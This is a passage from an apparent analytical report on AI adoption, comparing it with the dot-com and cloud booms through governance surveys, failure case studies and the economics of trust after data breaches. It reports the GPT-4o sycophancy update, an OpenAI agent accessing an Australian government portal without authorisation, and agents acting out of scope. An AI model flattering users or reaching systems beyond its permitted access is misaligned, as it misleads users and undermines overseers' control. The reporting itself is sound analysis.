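The model also helps explain why the market crashed instead of correcting itself. Venture capitalists see the early failures first and switch to smaller companies. The venture capitalists' own investors find out later and can't tell a large bet from a small one. They also know that venture capitalists share in the profits without bearing the losses, so they stop investing just as the venture capitalists are starting to choose better.

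Goldfarb and colleagues think the belief in getting big fast also deterred competitors. Webvan, an online grocer, spent about $1 billion on expanding into many cities and failed. Without that belief, several smaller grocers might have tried different methods in different places, and one might have found a method that worked. The researchers admit that the evidence for this deterrent effect is thin, since it rests on the fairly high survival rate of the companies that did enter. Their model can also produce many other histories, and they chose one that resembled the dot-com boom. The model shows how copying could have caused the boom and crash, but does not prove that it did.

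### When growth outruns demand

Getting big fast can fail even where a larger company has an advantage. In *Getting Big Too Fast*, Sterman, Henderson and colleagues simulated 40 years of competition between two companies selling a new product, such as a camcorder. In the simulation, each company's unit costs fall by 30% whenever its total output to date doubles, so a company that sells more early can undercut its rival later.

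The researchers gave each company one of two strategies. An aggressive company cuts its prices and tries to build enough capacity to supply at least 80% of the market. A conservative company aims for half, or less if it fears that the industry is building too much capacity. In the more realistic version of the simulation, capacity takes an average of a year to adjust, and managers forecast demand by assuming that recent growth will continue.

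Demand rises, peaks and then falls, because eventually most people who want the product own one and buy only replacements. The peak comes after about six years in the fast market and about 20 in the slow one. The table gives each company's total profit in billions of dollars, with later profits discounted.

| Strategies | Fast market, capacity adjusts at once | Slow market, capacity adjusts late | Fast market, capacity adjusts late |
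|---|---|---|---|
| Both conservative | 7.6 each | 3.5 each | 1.9 each |
| One aggressive, one conservative | 9.4 and 4.8 | 4.8 and 0.9 | −1.7 and 0.2 |
| Both aggressive | 6.5 each | −7.0 each | −19.7 each |

If capacity adjusts immediately, a company does better by being aggressive whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both held back. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the two insurers faced earlier.

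If capacity adjusts late and the market is slow, each company wants to be the only aggressive one. Sterman and colleagues also call this a prisoner's dilemma, but their figures fit a game of chicken better, because a company with an aggressive rival earns $0.9 billion if it backs down and loses $7 billion if it is aggressive too.

If capacity adjusts late and the market grows fast, the aggressive company loses money even when its rival gives way. It gets the cost advantage it wanted, with unit costs 57% lower than its rival's by the end of the simulation. But it has built capacity for growth that has stopped, so for a time it pays for all of that capacity and uses less than half.

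Something similar happened to JDS Uniphase, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks. It expanded rapidly in the late 1990s, and the collapse in demand took it by surprise. It lost roughly $60 billion between 2001 and 2003 and eventually cut 81% of its jobs.

The simulation leaves out bankruptcy, and including it would make the aggressive strategy look worse. The simulation also assumes that companies can't use spare capacity to make something else, which makes that strategy look worse than it may be. For AI, the danger of being left with spare capacity is greater for a company that builds data centres than for our insurer, which can rent a model and pay for fewer calls when demand falls.

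The insurer could still outgrow its staff. Oliva, Sterman and Giese (2003), in *Limits to Growth in the New Economy*, point out that many dot-coms grew too quickly to fill orders or serve customers well. Supporters of "get big fast" had concentrated on the forces that help a large company grow larger and neglected those that limit its growth, such as worsening service. The paper models online retail, including service quality and staff skill and turnover, and uses Amazon's part of the book market as a test case. If our insurer's assistant hands difficult calls to human specialists, a sudden countrywide launch could send them far more calls than they can answer, and new specialists take time to train.

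### Rewards for looking modern

Companies sometimes profit from a new technology before they have done anything with it. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that changed their names to internet-style "dotcom" names. It used an event study, which estimates the effect of news by comparing a share's return with the return expected without the news. Over the ten days around the announcement of the new name, the shares returned about 74 percentage points more than expected. The gain was similar regardless of how much the company had to do with the internet, and the researchers saw no sign that it faded afterwards.

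After the crash, companies began removing "dotcom" from their names. In a later study, Rau and other researchers found that these companies' shares gained about 64% more than expected over the sixty days around the announcement. Investors seem to have rewarded whatever was in fashion.

In one case from the AI boom, the shoe company Allbirds announced in April 2026 that it would become a provider of AI computing infrastructure, a business in which it had no experience. Its shares rose 600% that afternoon, as Wahba (2026) reported in *From wool sneakers to GPUs*. This was a plan for a different business rather than a change of name, but investors had only the announcement to judge it by.

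Fashion can also benefit the person who decides whether to adopt a technology. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) covers 109 large American companies and eight technologies or methods that had been fashionable, including e-commerce and data warehouses. When the press mentioned a company more often alongside a technology that was growing in popularity, the company's reputation tended to improve the next year, even if it had not invested in the technology. Its chief executive's pay also tended to rise.

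Companies that spent more than their peers on fashionable technology performed worse in the following year but better by the third. Each additional $1 million of this spending was associated with about $45,000 more in pay for the chief executive, regardless of how the company performed. Companies gained no reputation from technologies whose press coverage had already peaked. These are correlations among large companies, and successful companies may attract more press. Still, they suggest that a chief executive may have a personal reason to adopt a technology while it is in the news, whether or not that is the best time for the company.

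### What surveys say about early AI adopters

Many companies have yet to see a financial return from AI. In a global survey of chief executives, 56% said that AI had brought their companies neither higher revenue nor lower costs, according to PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026). Only about a quarter reported lower costs.

The survey also found that 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk. PwC suggests that the others may be getting poor returns because, without such an approach, they lack the confidence to use AI widely. The returns could just as plausibly come first, since a company that already earns money from AI has more reason to write rules for it. PwC also sells risk-management advice, so it has an interest in the first explanation.

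Executives at the companies that AI has changed most are far more likely to say that it gives them an advantage. AICPA and CIMA's *Global Survey Reveals Growing AI Adoption Gap* (2026) reports on an autumn 2025 survey of 1,735 executives by the two accountancy bodies and North Carolina State University. Of these executives, 453 said that AI was already affecting their company's business model "mostly" or "extensively", and 73% of that group said that it gave them a strategic advantage. The figure for the whole sample was 27%, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI early adopters pull ahead but face rising risk, global report finds*, so only about one in ten of the remaining executives reported an advantage.

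The 453 executives who used AI most successfully were also more worried about it. Of these, 69% called AI a major risk or one of their company's top ten risks, compared with 46% of the whole sample. They may have more to lose or have learned about problems that other companies haven't yet faced.

AICPA and CIMA call the 453 companies "early adopters", but the survey sorted them by how much AI had affected their business, not by when they began to use it. Suppose 100 insurers adopt AI early. It transforms 30 of them, and the other 70 give up or barely use it. The survey's method would count only the 30 as early adopters. Nearly all of them might report an advantage, even though adopting early had failed for the other 70. Researchers made much the same mistake when they left failed pioneers out of their samples.

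The successful companies may also have been better run to begin with. About half of the 453 said they had the skilled people they needed for generative AI, compared with about one in seven of the others. A company with good engineers and modern computer systems would probably have done well even if it had started a year later. An executive who has staked money and reputation on AI is also not a neutral judge of whether it works, especially if investors and the press reward companies that seem to be ahead.

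Company accounts would be better evidence than opinions. A good study would follow companies from before they adopted AI, including those that gave it up, and compare them with similar companies that adopted later. It would also need several years of data, because if AI resembles the technologies Wang studied, many companies that now report no benefit are in the costly first year, and some will do better by the third.

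Even a real gain may not last. If our insurer saves $5 million a year with its assistant and its rivals buy an equally good one two years later, competition may force them all to pass the savings on to drivers as lower premiums. The insurer would have gained about $10 million by being early, minus the cost of its early mistakes, and would no longer have a lead.

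## Is AI adoption following the same pattern?

AI adoption resembles the move to the cloud more than the dot-com boom. Most large companies know AI carries risks and have rules for it, but many bypass the rules or haven't updated them for AI agents. Competition may be part of the reason, although the public record of four well-known failures shows little sign of it.

### What executives say

Several companies published surveys in 2026 about AI governance, the rules and people through which a company approves and supervises its use of AI. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed finance chiefs in the second quarter, and its competitor EY (2026) released a survey in September. The security company TrendAI commissioned a survey and reported on it in *Organisations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026). In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec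 (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne.

| Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 finance chiefs at North American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion (Deloitte) | Balancing pressure to deploy AI quickly against managing risk is the biggest challenge in developing an effective governance framework | 59% |
| 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion (EY) | Their company has bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster | 47% |
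| 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million (Vanson Bourne) | Their company needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% |
| 3,700 IT and business decision-makers in 23 countries (TrendAI) | They have felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns | 67% |

None of these answers shows that a company neglected a risk because of a rival. Deloitte asked what makes good rules hard to develop, so a finance chief who thinks her company balances speed and risk well could still have given the most common answer. The 87% is also unsurprising, since few managers would say their company's controls need no improvement.

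EY's 47% includes companies that bypassed their process once as well as any that do it every week. Neely (2026) writes in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that they did so to meet a deployment deadline, while Gonzalez (2026) writes in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that they did so to deploy AI faster. Neither mentions who set the pace. EY had only 202 respondents, so even if it chose them at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 54%.

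TrendAI's survey comes closest to measuring competitive pressure. One in seven respondents described their security concerns as "extreme" but overrode them to keep pace with competitors and with demand inside the company. The survey result doesn't separate these two pressures, so some respondents may have been responding only to internal demand, such as a sales team that wanted a chatbot.

The wording of a question can even reverse the result. In March, a separate EY (2026) poll asked 500 executives at large US technology companies to choose between two descriptions of their company's priorities. 85% chose speed to market, with the company managing risks as the technology evolved, and 15% chose "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". But only 26% of Vanson Bourne's respondents named deploying AI as quickly as possible among their highest priorities, while 45% named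 strong governance, access controls and responsible use. Technology companies may well be in more of a hurry than others, but EY also offered no option between speed and exhaustive vetting, so an executive whose company tests for three months and then launches in a few states had no good answer.

Vanson Bourne also found that 46% of companies that had quickly deployed or expanded AI reported problems with security, privacy, regulation or compliance. Pogorelec gives no matching figure for slower companies, so it is unclear whether speed made these problems more common.

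### What the sponsors sell

TrendAI sells AI security, and EY and Deloitte advise companies on managing risk. Pogorelec does not name the sponsor of the Vanson Bourne survey but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy. Such companies benefit if their surveys find a gap that their products or services can fill. They can get that result without making up data, because they choose the questions, the respondents and the headline figures.

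The people who answer have motives too. A security manager who reports a gap is also making a case for a larger budget. But an executive may not want to admit, even anonymously, that her company ignored its own rules, so the 47% could be too low.

In EY's March poll, 78% said that AI adoption was outpacing their company's ability to manage the risks. In an IBM survey, 77% of technology executives said adoption had outpaced governance, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because IBM sells AI governance software and so has the same incentive as EY. The same article reports that 96% of respondents to a OneTrust survey said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. That result also suits its sponsor, since OneTrust sells software meant to speed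 up governance work.

Questions about specific controls are more informative than questions about whether governance is keeping up, and they suggest that companies write rules faster than they enforce them:

- In EY's September survey, 98% of companies had a formal AI policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.
- Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, another security company. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident their agents had no more access than they needed. Only about a third set agents up with the minimum access necessary.
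- In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders, 21% said their organisation had mature governance for AI agents.

These sponsors also have something to sell, and "mature" is a matter of opinion. But when an executive admits that her company can't detect unauthorised agents, her staff could check that claim. Definitions also affect the figures. Only 38% of organisations in TrendAI's survey had a "comprehensive" AI policy, compared with 98% in EY's, but EY asked about any formal policy and surveyed only large listed companies.

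### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

In part of its training process, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

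Before launch, the update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compares results from a small number of users given the new version with results from users of the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had not added a test for it to the launch process. It launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

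OpenAI finished the launch on a Friday. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

By OpenAI's own account, this meets the test for an afterthought, because the company knew of the risk, had no control designed for it and added one only after the update went wrong. The managers may deserve some leniency, though, since testers may often feel that something is slightly off about a model that turns out to be fine. OpenAI does not report how often that happens.

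OpenAI did not mention a rival or a deadline in its explanation of the update. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which is a fast pace, but this one went through the usual checks. The managers seem to have trusted the wrong evidence.

The episode also shows that a staged release can miss problems if it measures only user satisfaction. OpenAI tried the update on a few users first, but it measured whether they liked the answers. If our insurer tried its assistant on 300 callers and asked only how satisfied they were, a caller wrongly told that her policy covered the damage would probably give it the top rating.

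### Screenshots of everything

In May 2024, less than three weeks after Satya Nadella told staff to put security first, Microsoft announced Recall, the main AI feature of a new line of PCs. Recall took frequent screenshots of the user's activity so that the user could search for it later.

Before the PCs went on sale, researchers found that someone without administrator access could get at any user's Recall screenshots on the same PC, and that Recall did little or nothing to hide sensitive information, according to *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*. Microsoft had planned to turn Recall on by default, but it soon promised better security and agreed to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on.

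The criticism continued after that. On June 13, five days before the planned release, Microsoft announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would go first to volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. That same day, Brad Smith answered questions in Congress about Microsoft's security failures. The new PCs went on sale without their headline feature, as Windows Central's *Microsoft postpones Windows Recall after major backlash* (2024) reported.

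Recall does not strictly meet the test, because Microsoft fixed the plan before launch. But the company did so only under outside pressure, and the risk was obvious. Anyone who shares a computer with a relative could have worried about a searchable record of everything on the screen.

The evidence of haste is stronger here than in the GPT-4o case, since Microsoft had tied Recall, an unfinished feature, to the sale date of new hardware. It is unclear whether Microsoft set that date with a rival in mind. It also gave up the date once the criticism became damaging, so the pressure to launch had limits. Recall's faults were in the news every day, whereas customers couldn't see the old signing keys that Microsoft had left in place for years.

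### The password was 123456

Many McDonald's restaurants recruit through a website where applicants chat with Olivia, an AI assistant supplied by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, found a login page for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both the username and the password, which gave them control of a test restaurant. The system numbered each application, and by changing the number in a request they could read other people's names, contact details and chats with Olivia. They estimated that the flaw exposed up to 64 million records.

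Carroll and Curry reported the problem, and Paradox fixed it within about a day. Paradox said that nobody had used the test account since 2019, that it should have closed the account, and that only the researchers had got in. McDonald's blamed Paradox.

The website had a weak password and did not check who was allowed to see each record. Web programmers had known about both mistakes for decades, and they had little to do with AI. The failure meets the test because the fix came only after outsiders found the fault. As the deployer, McDonald's could have asked for an independent security check before it sent applicants to the site.

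Paradox had about six years to close the account, so the record doesn't suggest that competition, or even haste, was the cause. The lapse was closer to Microsoft forgetting to retire a signing key from 2016 that still worked, or Equifax forgetting to renew its certificates. Companies may be creating the same problem with AI agents. In EMA's survey, 30% of agent pilots had ended or stopped indefinitely, and many of those agents still had their login details and access to live systems.

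### A test that reached Australia

According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website in June 2026 and opened public and non-public files. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

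The government did not find out about the breach until September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, reports that officials were furious about the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages later revealed delays in Canberra as well. In the same magazine, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

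OpenAI had not launched anything. Testing most software for an extra month delays the product but doesn't harm strangers. An AI agent with internet access can harm them while its developer is still testing it, so a longer test is safer only if the company controls what the agent can reach. Before our insurer tests an agent that can pay claims, it should likewise make sure the agent can't send real money.

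It is harder to say whether OpenAI treated the risk as an afterthought. The company called this "a new kind of cyber incident", which partly suggests that it could not have known the risk. That defence is not very strong, because a developer that trains agents to find their way around websites can expect them to enter some they shouldn't. But a fair verdict also depends on what limits, if any, OpenAI had placed on its agents, and whether those limits failed. The slow disclosure is easier to judge, because companies have long known that they should tell the victim of a breach promptly. OpenAI accepts that it should have handled its response better.

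A launch date cannot explain an accident that happened during training. Developers compete to train better models, and that may have encouraged OpenAI to take risks, but OpenAI did not blame competition in its apology.

The lack of evidence about rivals in these four cases is not very reassuring. Companies wrote many of the accounts themselves, and they have little reason to volunteer that they rushed to catch up with a competitor. The most revealing evidence about Facebook came from internal discussions that the government later described in its complaint, and nobody has published a comparable record for these four cases.

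### What AI shares with the earlier booms

Like the web and the cloud, AI is a general-purpose technology that companies in almost every industry can use for many kinds of work, so its risks are hard to list in advance. A bank can use the same model to summarise meetings and to decide who gets a loan, and it may adopt the model for the first use without much scrutiny before somebody tries the second. In Deloitte's survey of finance chiefs, 93% said their organisations used AI across several important functions, at least modestly. Less than three years earlier, 66% had said their companies were still experimenting with generative AI or only reading and talking about it.

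Responsibility is also unclear, as it was when companies moved to the cloud. Deloitte asked the finance chiefs who owned AI governance at their organisations. A third named the chief information security officer, 19% named themselves, 12% named the chief executive and 8% named a committee set up for the purpose. Only 0.5%, or one person out of 200, named the chief risk officer. Companies can sensibly give the job to different people, but a security chief may be a poor choice to judge whether an insurer's assistant explains a policy correctly. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owned a decision.

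Staff can bypass the official process as easily as they could with the cloud. Almost a third of Vanson Bourne's respondents reported that unapproved AI tools were in use. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications. In EY's March poll, 45% of technology executives said that employees' use of unauthorised AI tools had caused a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes suspected leaks.

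Companies also often add controls late. EY's September survey found that 91% of companies were testing or using AI agents, and about half of those had not updated their governance to cover them. Yahoo reconsidered security when it wanted to use Hadoop for more sensitive data. A company skips that step if it lets its chatbot issue refunds under rules written for answering questions. Deloitte argues that adding oversight to agents later will probably be slower and more expensive than designing it at the start. This is plausible, but Deloitte gives no figures for the time or the expense.

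### What is different about AI

Most ordinary programs do the same thing each time they receive the same input, so an engineer who can reproduce a fault can usually find it and check that the repair worked. An AI system may answer the same question correctly in a test and incorrectly an hour later. Suppose our insurer's assistant misstates coverage in one call out of 1,000, at random. If the insurer tests it on 500 calls, the fault has a 61% chance of never appearing. The insurer would need to test about 3,000 calls for the fault to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and someone would still have to notice it. At 10,000 calls a month, the assistant would mislead about ten customers every month.

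Agents also act, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads it. In EMA's survey, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act outside their intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation. Only 32% could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and human intervention. If the insurer's agent approved a claim every 30 seconds and overpaid each one by $500, the insurer would lose $240,000 in the four hours it might take to stop the agent. Even so, 41% of the 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed by EY and Oxford Economics said their organisations let agents make or approve important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems with them and recover from their failures.

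Many companies may rely on the same model, so one fault could affect them all. The cloud already created this danger, as the Amazon failure of October 2025 showed, but an outage is easier to notice than a model that gives wrong answers and still appears to be working. If ten insurers built their assistants on one model and it misunderstood a common clause about hire cars, customers of all ten could get the same wrong answer, and checking with a second insurer could seem to confirm it. The errors would not match exactly, because each insurer adds its own documents and instructions. A shared model also makes repairs quicker, since OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o for all its ChatGPT users in about a day.

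Finally, models change within months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Our insurer might spend a quarter on testing, so the version it tested could be out of date by the time it finished. Developers often let business customers keep an older version for a while, but those customers miss the improvements and eventually have to move and test again. Companies that moved to the cloud also had to deal with changing services, but a storage service did not suddenly become able to do a very different task, such as negotiating with customers.

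Not all of these differences make AI more dangerous to adopt. A company that finds a fault can sometimes correct it by changing a sentence in the assistant's instructions, which is much cheaper than recalling a car. Variation in answers is also familiar from human staff, who forget things and have bad days. But a manager who has only overseen ordinary software may expect one successful test to prove more than it does.

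### The rules came first this time

Many companies now have people and procedures for managing the risks of AI before they deploy it widely. Besides the 98% of large US companies that have a formal policy, almost all of the 975 senior executives in EY's (2025) survey had at least plans to introduce the responsible-AI measures it asked about, with fewer than 2% having none. Executives can easily claim to have plans, and PwC's figure for companies that have formalised their approach to AI risk is much lower, at 51%. Even so, far fewer dot-coms would probably have made similar claims about customer privacy in 1996.

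In EY's March poll, half of the technology executives said their AI governance or ethics leaders could stop an important or profitable project on their own authority. Another 42% said this required the board or the chief executive. Ali and colleagues interviewed responsible AI workers a few years earlier, and those workers described having much less influence. Their influence may have grown since then, or executives may rate these powers more highly than the people who would have to use them.

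Among companies in EY's September survey that formally reviewed their AI deployments, 92% found problems, and the reviews affected decisions about deployment, according to Neely. EY sells such reviews, but a careful review of a new AI system would probably find at least one problem anyway.

The share of companies that had bypassed a formal process, 47%, also depends on how many companies had one. A start-up with no governance at all would have counted as not having bypassed a process. If more companies adopt one, the share that have bypassed it could rise even while their products become safer.

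The contrast with the past is also easy to exaggerate. American principles for protecting personal data were more than 20 years old when the web took off, and federal security guidelines for banks existed before Capital One moved to the cloud. Microsoft had required security reviews of its main products since 2004, yet Recall still got within five days of its planned public release. Rules that predate a technology help only if someone applies them to it. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78% of 950 business leaders lacked strong confidence that their company could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days.

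### The trouble with famous failures

Like the famous big data failures, these four AI cases cannot show how often projects fail. They are also convenient examples, because each illustrates a different kind of mistake. Adding the robotaxi company Cruise or the chatbot company Character.AI would make AI look more dangerous, while replacing the McDonald's case with Travelers' limited launch would make companies look more careful.

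AI failures are also hard to compare with those from earlier booms because the evidence differs. Investigators had years to study Equifax and Facebook and could demand documents from them, while much of what we know about recent AI failures comes from apologies and news reports. Some AI failures that have already happened may not come to light for years. But public interest in AI may also increase the number of failures reported, because newspapers will cover a chatbot's mistake that they would have ignored in a call centre.

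Hindsight affects our view of the earlier booms more than our view of AI adoption, because we know how the booms ended. In 1999 people could reasonably have thought that online shops were handling card security well, since the padlock in the browser worked and the card thefts by the hacker Maxus were not yet public. Some of today's AI controls may look just as misplaced in ten years, and some of today's worries may prove unfounded, as did the early fear that Amazon could not run a secure data centre.

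A better comparison would start with launches rather than scandals, much as Goldfarb and colleagues started with the dot-coms' business plans. Researchers could list every AI customer-service assistant that large insurers launched in 2026, record the controls each had at launch, and count its harmful errors over the next three years. The insurers would have to share their call records, including those of customers who never complained.

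## What is trust worth to a company, and does losing it cost much?

Customers who trust a company will often pay it more or stay with it longer, so it can lose money by cutting corners. The loss is usually smaller than warnings about reputation suggest. After a data breach, a company's shares typically fall by about 1%, and its customers mostly return to their old habits within a few months. Companies lose much more if they deceive people they depend on, such as investors, or if a regulator can stop them from operating.

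### Why customers pay for a good name

Trust is most valuable when customers can't judge a product before they buy it. Bad products can then drive out good ones, as in the used-car example that Anderson borrowed from Akerlof. Anderson and Moore add in *The Economics of Information Security* that a software company may not know how secure its own product is. Similarly, our insurer can tell drivers that its claims assistant gives correct answers, but drivers can't check, and the insurer may not know how often the assistant is wrong.

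An independent certificate could help buyers, but only if the certifier has a reason to be strict. Anderson describes a European scheme in which vendors paid for the evaluation of their own security products, which gave them an incentive to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions or finish soonest. Certificates can also attract dishonest sellers, who gain the most from looking honest. Anderson and Moore cite Edelman's finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor.

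A company's wish to keep its customers may work better. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when it is enough to make a company keep its promises. In their model, no court enforces promises and managers care only about money. But if a company sells one customer a worse product than it promised, every customer knows by the next round, and nobody trusts it again.

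Even this does not keep companies honest if competition has driven the price down to the cost of making a good product. A company that makes no profit on honest sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so it earns more by cheating once and selling them a worse product at the same price. Customers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for any quality they can't see. Good products reach the market only if customers pay enough above cost that a company earns more by staying honest than by cheating. Klein and Leffler point out that Adam Smith had a similar idea in 1776, when he attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the precious metals people entrusted to them.

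The extra profit attracts new companies, which could compete it away. Klein and Leffler argue that companies compete for it partly by spending on things that lose their value along with the company's good name, such as advertising. An expensive brand is then a sign that its owner has a lot to lose. This probably doesn't hold for search advertisements, which a company can buy a few at a time without risking much money on its name. Edelman found that 4.4% of the companies that bought advertisements from a search engine were untrustworthy, compared with 2.7% of those at the top of the ordinary results.

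### When trust makes care worthwhile

A simple formula shows when the fear of losing trust should keep a company careful. Suppose our insurer earns an extra profit of P each year because customers expect it to be reliable. This is its trust premium. If the premium continues indefinitely and the insurer discounts future money at a yearly rate r, it is worth P/r today. Cutting care would save the insurer S now. There is a chance q that the cut causes a failure that becomes known, after which a share d of the customers leaves for good. Care pays if

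q × d × P/r ≥ S

With a premium of $2 million a year and a discount rate of 10%, trust is worth $20 million. Suppose that cutting care saves $5 million and that q is 0.5. If 5% of customers would leave, the expected loss is only $0.5 million, so the insurer cuts care. If 60% would leave, the expected loss is $6 million, so the insurer maintains care. The expected loss equals the saving when half the customers would leave.

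The result depends heavily on how long customers stay away. The table uses the same numbers but adds a case where customers return after three months.

| Customers who leave | Expected loss if they never return | Expected loss if they return after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500,000 | $12,500 |
| 60% | $6 million | $150,000 |
| 100% | $10 million | $250,000 |

If customers forgive the insurer within three months, it could lose all of them and still gain overall by cutting care. Klein and Leffler similarly conclude that keeping a company honest takes a higher price premium if customers can forget the cheating or if new ones arrive who haven't heard about it.

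The formula counts only lost trust. The insurer should add compensation, fines and repairs to the left-hand side, because they would also discourage it from cutting care. Companies also have an incentive to hide failures, since this lowers q, and with it their expected loss, and may be cheaper than preventing them.

### What investors do after a data breach

Researchers have studied data breaches more than most other failures of trust, partly because they can track listed companies' share prices daily. They mostly use event studies, as researchers did for companies that took dotcom names.

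Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, collected 307 cyberattacks by outsiders on American companies between 2005 and 2017 in which personal data was lost. In their main share-price comparison, which covers 165 of these attacks, the shares returned on average about 0.8% less than expected over the three days around the announcement. The shortfall was 1.1% when the attackers got financial information, such as card or Social Security numbers. Otherwise it was about 0.2%, too small to distinguish from chance. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, puts the average loss from breaches of personal data at $607 million. The sum is large because the companies were large, worth $54.2 billion on average.

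Other studies find falls of a similar size. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) reports that shares fell by 1 to 1.5% around data breaches, and by about as much around 2,700 other events that damaged companies' reputations. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) found an average fall of 0.89%, using news reports from 2012 to 2022.

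But Maréchal and colleagues doubt that this average reflects a real effect. Shares swing more than usual around a cyber incident, and the shares of similar companies tend to move together, so 100 incidents provide less evidence than 100 unrelated events would. After the researchers corrected for both problems, the average fall was no longer statistically significant. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3%, and so did health companies, with 5.2%. But the researchers made many comparisons, across types of attack, sectors, years and news sources, so a few could look important by chance.

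Some earlier studies disagree more sharply. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) reviews research with findings that range from losses of 15 to 18% over the year after an attack to small gains. Results over long periods are harder to interpret because many other things can affect a company in a year.

### How much of the fall is lost trust?

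A company's shares can fall because investors expect lawsuits and repair bills, even if no customer leaves. Kamiya and colleagues tried to separate these costs from other losses. They found that companies lost a total of $104 billion in market value after 75 attacks. The companies' known direct costs came to about $1 billion, which left 99% of the loss unexplained.

That percentage is much too high to use as an estimate of lost trust. The 75 attacks are only those after which the share price fell, and share prices often fall by chance. The researchers had cost figures for only 21 of the attacks, and their total in effect treats the other 54 as costing nothing. Among the 21, direct costs explained about 6.5% of the loss. The rest includes any lost trust, but also everything else that might worry investors, such as future security spending or the discovery that the company is riskier than they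 thought.

Lost customers seem to explain part of this loss. Kamiya and colleagues found that the unexplained loss was larger when sales growth slowed more. In the three years after an attack that exposed financial information, companies' sales growth was about 3.2 percentage points lower than that of similar companies, allowing for earlier differences. Most of the effect came from large companies and retailers. The effect on sales growth only just met the weakest of the study's three standards of statistical significance. Growth might also slow because a company diverts money from expansion to security.

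A fall of 1% could still be enough to make care worthwhile, depending on how much care reduces the risk of a breach. If our insurer is worth $2 billion, a 1% fall is $20 million. If cutting care raised the chance of a breach from zero to 50%, the expected loss would be $10 million, twice the $5 million the insurer saves. But if even a careful insurer had a 40% chance of a breach, the cut would add only $2 million to the expected loss, and the insurer would still save money.

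Company accounts also help show whether breaches do lasting damage. Mutallimov and colleagues compared listed American companies hit by 338 attacks with similar companies that had no recorded attack, following their accounts from a year before to a year after. After a data breach, companies spent more on equipment, and three quarters later their liabilities were about 13% higher than expected, but their operating income showed no lasting fall.

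Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's systems and demand payment, did reduce operating income three and four quarters later. It stops a company from serving customers, whereas a data breach mainly gives them a reason to distrust it. The contrast suggests interruptions cost companies more profit than lost trust does. The analysis covered many lines of the accounts, so any single result could be a fluke, but records of what customers do after a breach suggest the same conclusion.

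### What customers do after a data breach

Customers react to data breaches, but they often stay. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, studied an Indian food delivery platform that had exposed users' names, email addresses and passwords. Digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash payments, even though the breach had not exposed any payment details. Three months later the gap had disappeared. Few customers left, and customers who had mostly paid digitally were less likely to leave than others. Breaches at an online grocer and a bank had weaker effects.

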